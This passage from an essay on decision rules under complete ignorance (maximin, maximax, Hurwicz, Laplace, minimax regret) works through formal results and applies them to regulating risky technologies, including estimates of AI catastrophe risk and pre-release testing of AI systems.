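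- If *a* is at least as good as *b* in every state, she likes it at least as much, and if it is better in every state, she prefers it.
- She does not care which state brings which payoff.
- If neither of two acts distinguishes between two states, merging those states into one, or splitting them again, does not change how she ranks the acts.

Maskin thinks the last condition, more than any other, expresses the idea of complete ignorance. An agent who knows nothing about the states has no reason to care how finely her list divides them.

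Together, the four conditions imply that the agent is indifferent between any two acts with the same best and the same worst outcome. The proof can be illustrated with two acts, written as lists of their payoffs in three states: (1, 1, 100) and (100, 100, 1). Each act has the same payoff in the first two states, so the agent can merge those states, which leaves (1, 100) and (100, 1). These differ only in which state brings which payoff, so she is indifferent between them, and therefore also between the original two acts. She is also indifferent to reordering the payoffs of the second act, and so is indifferent between (1, 1, 100) and (1, 100, 100).

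Raising the middle payoff of (1, 1, 100) in steps gives (1, 2, 100), (1, 99, 100) and (1, 100, 100). No step makes the act worse in any state, so each act is at least as good as the one before. But the first and last are equally good, so all four must be.

The theorem allows any rule that depends only on the two extremes and ranks an act higher when both of its extremes are better, not just Hurwicz's formula. To get a fixed α, Milnor added continuity and the requirement that choices stay the same when the agent changes the zero point or unit of her utility scale. Even then α may be anything from 0 to 1, so maximax satisfies all these conditions and the theorem can't be used to defend the compromise against it.

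Hurwicz's rule also has a serious drawback, because it ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, (1, 2, 100) and (1, 99, 100) tie at every α, although the second weakly dominates the first and seems obviously better. In Peterson's example, the agent with α = 0.85 chooses act 1, even though act 2 is better in four of the six states and has an average payoff of about 71, against 41 for act 1.

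Pettigrew's *On choosing how to choose* suggests amending rules of this kind so that they never permit a weakly dominated act. This breaks the tie, but the rule can still ignore the middle outcome. If the second act were (0.99, 99, 100), neither act would dominate the other, and an agent with any α below 1 would choose (1, 2, 100), giving up 97 units in the middle case to gain a hundredth of a unit in the worst case.

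A defender of the theorem might say that weak dominance makes sense only if there is a list of states. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, consider an agent who knows only the set of outcomes each act might have. They prove that two modest-looking conditions again leave only rules that depend on the best and worst outcomes. Weak dominance does not apply in their setting, because there are no states in which to compare the acts. Even so, most people would rather have 99 than 2 among the possible results, and that preference does not seem to depend on a list of states.

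### Gustafsson's proof

The conflict goes deeper than Hurwicz's rule. Gustafsson's impossibility theorem replaces the modest dominance condition with weak dominance, and his proof needs only three acts. Suppose act 1 pays 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, while act 2 pays 1 and then 2. They differ only in which state brings which payoff, so they rank equally. Now split the second state in two and add a third act:

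| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Act 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Act 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If splitting a state makes no difference, acts 1 and 2 still rank equally, and adding act 3 does not change that. Acts 2 and 3 also rank equally, because swapping the payoffs in states 1 and 2b turns one into the other. By transitivity, acts 1 and 3 rank equally. But act 3 is better than act 1 in state 2a and just as good in the other two states, so it weakly dominates act 1.

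The amended version of Hurwicz's rule avoids the dominated act but violates transitivity. All three acts have a best outcome of 2 and a worst of 1, so in pairwise choices the agent is indifferent between acts 1 and 2 and between acts 2 and 3. Yet she prefers act 3 to act 1, because act 3 dominates it.

Gustafsson uses the theorem to defend the Laplace rule, which gives every state the same probability. The standard complaint is that the rule's rankings depend on how the agent divides up the states. In his example, there are two states, and one act yields utilities of 8 and 2 while another yields 1 and 7. Their expected utilities are 5 and 4, so the first act ranks higher. Splitting the second state in two gives utilities of (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7), which changes the expected utilities to 4 and 5 and reverses the ranking. The game theorist Ken Binmore considered this objection fatal. Gustafsson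 answers that every rule that meets his other conditions must be sensitive to the division of states in some way, so the complaint cannot count against the Laplace rule alone.

This is a good reply, but it does not show that all such rules are equally sensitive to how states are divided. Under leximax, splitting a state can change the choice only when the best outcomes tie, whereas under the Laplace rule it can reverse a clear preference. The theorem also does not determine which list of states to use. Gustafsson considers counting two states as distinct only if some possible act would have different outcomes in them, but concedes that this would probably increase the number of states enormously.

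### Giving every outcome a weight

Pettigrew responds by keeping weak dominance and giving up the condition about splitting states. In *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, the agent ranks each act's outcomes from worst to best and gives each position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose there are three states and the weights are 0.5 for the worst outcome, 0.2 for the middle one and 0.3 for the best. Then (1, 2, 100) scores 30.9 and (1, 99, 100) scores 50.3, so they no longer tie. If no weight is zero, the rule always ranks an act above any act it weakly dominates.

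Maximin, maximax and Hurwicz's rule are special cases that put zero weight on some positions. Equal weights give the same ranking as the Laplace rule, including its reversal when a state is split. More generally, the agent needs new weights whenever her list of states gets longer.

The generalised rule counts both of method 2's catastrophes in the waste table. A planner chooses method 2 over method 1 only if the weight on the best outcome exceeds 800 times the weight on the worst plus 600 times the weight on the middle one. She must therefore put more than 99.8 per cent of the weight on the best case, however she divides the rest. The rule now takes middle outcomes into account, but it does not solve the problem of the £100 million bag, because a large enough prize still outweighs any finite loss as long as the best case has a fixed positive weight.

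Schwarz traces the trouble to a condition shared by all these rules, which is that it does not matter which state brings which payoff. Pettigrew finds the condition compelling, but Schwarz thinks it "looks insane" because it gives far-fetched possibilities the same standing as sensible ones. Schwarz thinks the finder should turn down the deal because finding a marked tetrahedron in a bag is far-fetched. Weights on the best, middle and worst outcomes cannot reflect that reason, since they would stay the same if the finder won on an empty bag and lost on a tetrahedron.

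## Decisions about risky technology

People often cannot agree on which possible outcomes of a new technology are far-fetched. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein imagines a technology whose benefits might be anything from zero to $2 trillion and whose costs anything from zero to human extinction, with no basis for putting a probability on any of these outcomes. A regulator who follows maximax allows the technology, and one who follows maximin bans it.

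### Does anyone choose in complete ignorance?

The conflict disappears if the regulator has probabilities, and some theorists think that everyone always does. Leonard Savage treated probabilities as personal degrees of belief that a person's choices reveal. Someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a reactor fails assigns a probability of about 0.3 to failure. The economist Milton Friedman followed Savage and rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Schwarz also doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign probabilities, but allows that the probabilities may be vague or indeterminate.

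The social theorist Jon Elster accepted that people can always be made to state a probability, but denied that they should act on it. In an example Sunstein quotes, a political scientist who is asked how likely Norway is to be a democracy in the year 3000 can produce a figure, but nobody would base a plan on it. Sunstein adds that an observer could infer subjective probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, though it doesn't follow that the dogs never face uncertainty.

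A Bayesian can answer that the regulator has to do something, and that she will do better if she states the probability behind her decision and lets others criticise it. That is a good reason to write probabilities down, but a probability that comes only from her choice cannot help her make that choice. If she bans the technology, she may be acting as if the risk were above 3 per cent, but she still has no evidence that it is.

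Assigning every state the same probability does not make up for missing evidence. Sunstein calls this rule, the principle of insufficient reason, essentially arbitrary, and Schwarz gives an example in which it leads to a bad bet. An agent who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, can bet on whether the next one will be black. If the agent treats black and each other possible colour as equally likely, they will bet against black.

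### Bounded uncertainty

Sunstein concedes that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators more often face what he calls bounded uncertainty, in which they know that a probability lies within a range, say 1 to 5 per cent, but not where in that range. Schwarz's vague probabilities are much the same, so the two disagree less than it first appears.

Within such limits a regulator can often use breakeven analysis, which means working out how likely a benefit must be for a measure to pay for itself. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, so it pays for itself whatever the probabilities. If the benefit could instead be only $50 million or $5 billion, the regulation would pay for itself if the chance of the larger benefit were above about 1 per cent. Officials who can say only that this chance lies between 2 and 30 per cent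 know enough to go ahead. If their range started at 0.1 per cent, it would include the breakeven point, and they would need either more information or another rule.

### What estimates of AI catastrophe settle

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are easy to find. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that researchers put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far higher. Shendruk objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that no data support such figures.

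Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of ten per cent is no longer choosing under ignorance. Because the loss would be everyone's life, a risk that high is far more than enough to justify almost any precaution that would remove it. Someone who believed the estimate and still followed maximax would be ignoring the most important thing they knew.

Such estimates settle much less for someone who has yet to decide whether to accept them. The answers seem to depend on the question. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, half of the researchers gave a probability of 5 per cent or more to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed the question. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked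 over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and concludes that they were not concerned about an existential threat. Both results could be accurate, because a person can answer "5 per cent" when asked for a number and still worry more about something else.

A regulator also needs to know how far a licence, a safety test or a ban would reduce the danger, which an overall forecast of catastrophe does not show. Some officials do at least compare the forecast with a threshold. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners, 61 per cent put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

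According to Axios, the researcher Jacob Coxon, on resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". That is a charge of recklessness, but it does not show that anyone at those companies reasons by maximax, which compares options only by their best possible outcomes. Someone who weighs a 10 per cent chance of extinction against the benefits and goes ahead may be terribly wrong, but she has taken the possible catastrophe into account.

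### When caution is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's case for caution, which Sunstein discusses, starts with a choice between two options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or get shot. If you choose B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximax leads you to choose A for an extra $50, while maximin leads you to choose B, as nearly everyone would.

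Gardiner explains the appeal of B by three conditions under which Rawls thought maximin reasonable:

- The agent has no reliable probabilities.
- She cares little for anything she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that she can hardly accept.

Rawls regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought the case for it was strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. Gardiner's precautionary principle is that we should take precautions against the worst case when these conditions hold.

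The first condition matters less in the example than the other two. If you learned that the chance of getting shot was one in twenty, you would still choose B. You would have reason to switch to A only if you learned that the chance was tiny. This fits the argument of *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that a wish to avoid risk supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does.

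Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, since otherwise anyone could block a project by inventing a disaster. But people who disagree about a technology will usually also disagree about which threats are realistic. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops met the conditions for maximin, but Sunstein remarks that this example now looks badly out of date.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, treat a state's possibility as a matter of degree. The agent gives each state a number from 0, for impossible, to 1, and the numbers need not add up to 1. In their version of minimax regret, she multiplies her regret in each state by that state's number. Suppose a new technology yields 100 if it goes well and −1,000 if it goes badly, while a ban yields 0. If the good state gets a 1, she allows the technology as long as the bad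 state gets less than 0.1.

Dominitz and Manski insist that these degrees are not probabilities. But in a choice this simple they work exactly like odds, because someone who maximises expected utility also allows the technology if failure is less than a tenth as likely as success. The agent still needs a reason to choose a number below or above 0.1.

### When maximax would be reasonable

Maximax is reasonable when Rawls's conditions are turned round. The agent has no reliable probabilities, every alternative is already about as bad as the gamble's worst case, and the gamble's best case is far better than anything else she could get. If Gardiner's option B meant getting shot whatever happened, option A, with its chance of $100, would be the obvious choice. Washkansky was in roughly this position in 1967. The demand for realism should apply to the best case too, since an invented benefit is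 no better a reason to act than an invented disaster.

This defence of maximax is as limited as Sunstein's, because the agent must first compare the worst cases, and other rules also recommend the gamble.

AI does not clearly meet either set of conditions. An article in Lawfare calls it a prime example of a technology that calls for a maximin, precautionary strategy, and people can hardly accept extinction. But Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so the condition that people care little about gains fails. A defender of caution might reply that a pause would only postpone the gains. This reply weakens Sunstein's point but doesn't refute it, because some people would die before the benefits arrived.

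The reversed conditions are more clearly unmet. Without further progress in AI, the world would still have its present diseases and wars, which are not nearly as bad as human extinction. A patient whose only hope is a drug that AI might discover could be in Washkansky's position, but building the system would also risk the lives of people who are not ill.

The better argument for going ahead is that others will build dangerous systems anyway, so one country's restraint would not remove the worst case. If this is true, building and restraint have the same worst case, and building may have a better best case. Sunstein endorses maximax in those circumstances. But restraint might still make a catastrophe less likely, and neither maximax nor maximin takes probability into account.

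### Strong precautions without maximin

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. In the later essay, he considers four objections to using it under ignorance. One is that ignorance does not exist, which he rejects, and another is that it is rare, which he largely grants. A third is that the argument is trivial, because people should of course pay $1 to escape a possible catastrophe, but real precautions are expensive and bring risks of their own. The remaining objection, from economists, is that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this because it presupposes probabilities that the agent lacks, though he thinks a version of the objection works if she knows that the chance of catastrophe lies within a range of very small values.

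His most persuasive point concerns budgets. Suppose a society faces twenty hazards that might be catastrophic and have unknown probabilities, and twenty others that would be extremely bad, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. Eliminating any one hazard is expensive. Under maximin, the society spends its money on the first group and may have nothing left for the second, even though some of those disasters are very likely.

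Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. His examples include AI. If we end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". Kaivanto (2025) similarly argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that weak forms of these two principles can guide AI governance together.

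It may seem odd to recommend strong precautions after rejecting most of the case for maximin. But maximin is a poor guide to most precautions, because they make a catastrophe less likely without making it impossible. Suppose a company can test an AI system before releasing it, at a cost of 1:

| | System is safe | Flaw that tests would catch | Flaw that tests would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release untested | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
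| Test, repair and release | 99 | 90 | −1,001 |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximax selects untested release and maximin selects no release. Hurwicz's rule never selects tested release, because untested release scores 1 more than it at every α. If no release is not an option, perhaps because competitors have already released something similar, even maximin selects untested release, because its worst case is slightly better than that of tested release.

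Minimax regret gives a better answer when choosing between the two kinds of release. The largest regret from testing is 1, and the largest from skipping the tests is 1,090. A breakeven calculation also supports testing as long as the chance of a catchable flaw is above about 0.1 per cent. A regulator could accept that the chance is that high without assigning a probability to extinction, so she can require tests while rejecting both maximin and maximax.

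### Rules as measures of robustness

Outside philosophy, analysts often face deep uncertainty, in which they cannot agree on the probabilities, the right model, or sometimes the value of the outcomes. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a forum post on the history of the field, traces the field's methods to work by the RAND Corporation and the US military in the late 1980s. Practitioners came to use computer models to explore many possible futures instead of forecasting the most likely one, and to look for "robust" plans, which do tolerably well in most of those futures.

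The rules for ignorance can serve as measures of robustness. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, treats an act's worst outcome as one such measure, and gives an example in which a planner must decide how much to spend on protecting a public facility from natural disasters. The total cost of each project, including any damage, varies over five scenarios. The table gives the lowest and highest totals in millions of dollars, together with the largest regret, which follows from the same figures:

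| Level of protection | Best case | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Very high protection is the most robust project if the planner compares worst cases, although it is the cheapest in only one of the five scenarios. If she compares best cases, she should build nothing. Under Hurwicz's rule, she moves from very high protection to none as α rises from below 1/7 to above 1/2, passing through every level in between. Regret favours low or medium protection. A planner who reports only that a project is "robust" therefore omits the rule she used to compare the projects, which determines the choice.

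Climate economists have used regret in this way. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 published model structures and ranks them by their largest regret. It uses expected values for uncertain parameters within a model, and regret only for the choice between models. Analysts of AI policy could divide the problem similarly, using frequencies for familiar failures and regret for disputes about how advanced systems will behave. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) already cites the main handbook on deep uncertainty and RAND's guide to robust decision making.

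### Unknown possibilities

All these measures require a list of what might happen. If the list is incomplete, a regulator cannot identify an act's best or worst outcome, and so cannot apply maximax or maximin with any confidence. Hansson calls the missing items unknown possibilities. The builders of the first nuclear bomb worried that it might set off a reaction throughout the atmosphere, but their calculations convinced them that it would not. They could not have made such calculations about a catastrophe that nobody had thought of.

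It would be hopeless to act on every such worry, since even a rise in pensions might lead to nuclear war through some unknown chain of events. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on earth. Researchers soon showed that polywater does not exist. If they had heeded the warning and stopped their experiments, we might still not know. Hansson therefore proposes four tests for deciding when unknown possibilities deserve weight:

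- Asymmetry: one option must involve more of this uncertainty than another. Introducing a new species of earthworm does, compared with leaving the soil alone, while raising pensions does not.
- Novelty: surprises come mainly from new phenomena. Physicists set aside fears about powerful accelerators because particles with as much energy or more already strike the earth from space.
- Limits in space and time: there is less to fear if the effects cannot spread far or last long.
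- Interference with complex systems in balance: people may be unable to restore an ecosystem or an economy after a major disturbance.

Advanced AI does badly on at least three of these. It is new, and people can copy software across the world in minutes. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) also describes generative AI as a complex system that people will deploy within other complex systems. Asymmetry is more debatable, because holding back could also have unforeseen effects, but releasing a new kind of system probably has more.

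Hansson advises avoiding the more uncertain option in serious cases. Howell thinks that some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI, and prefers rules for particular uses to general ones. Howell's approach suits harms that people can survive and correct, as Jane can survive a bad monkfish, but it is much less attractive if the first serious mistake could be impossible to survive or correct.

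Dominitz and Manski suggest bringing unlisted outcomes into the calculation by assuming limits on how good or bad they could be. Those limits might be narrow enough to settle the choice for a pesticide that breaks down within a week. But for advanced AI, the lower limit might have to be extinction, which would leave a regulator no better informed about the worst case than she was before.
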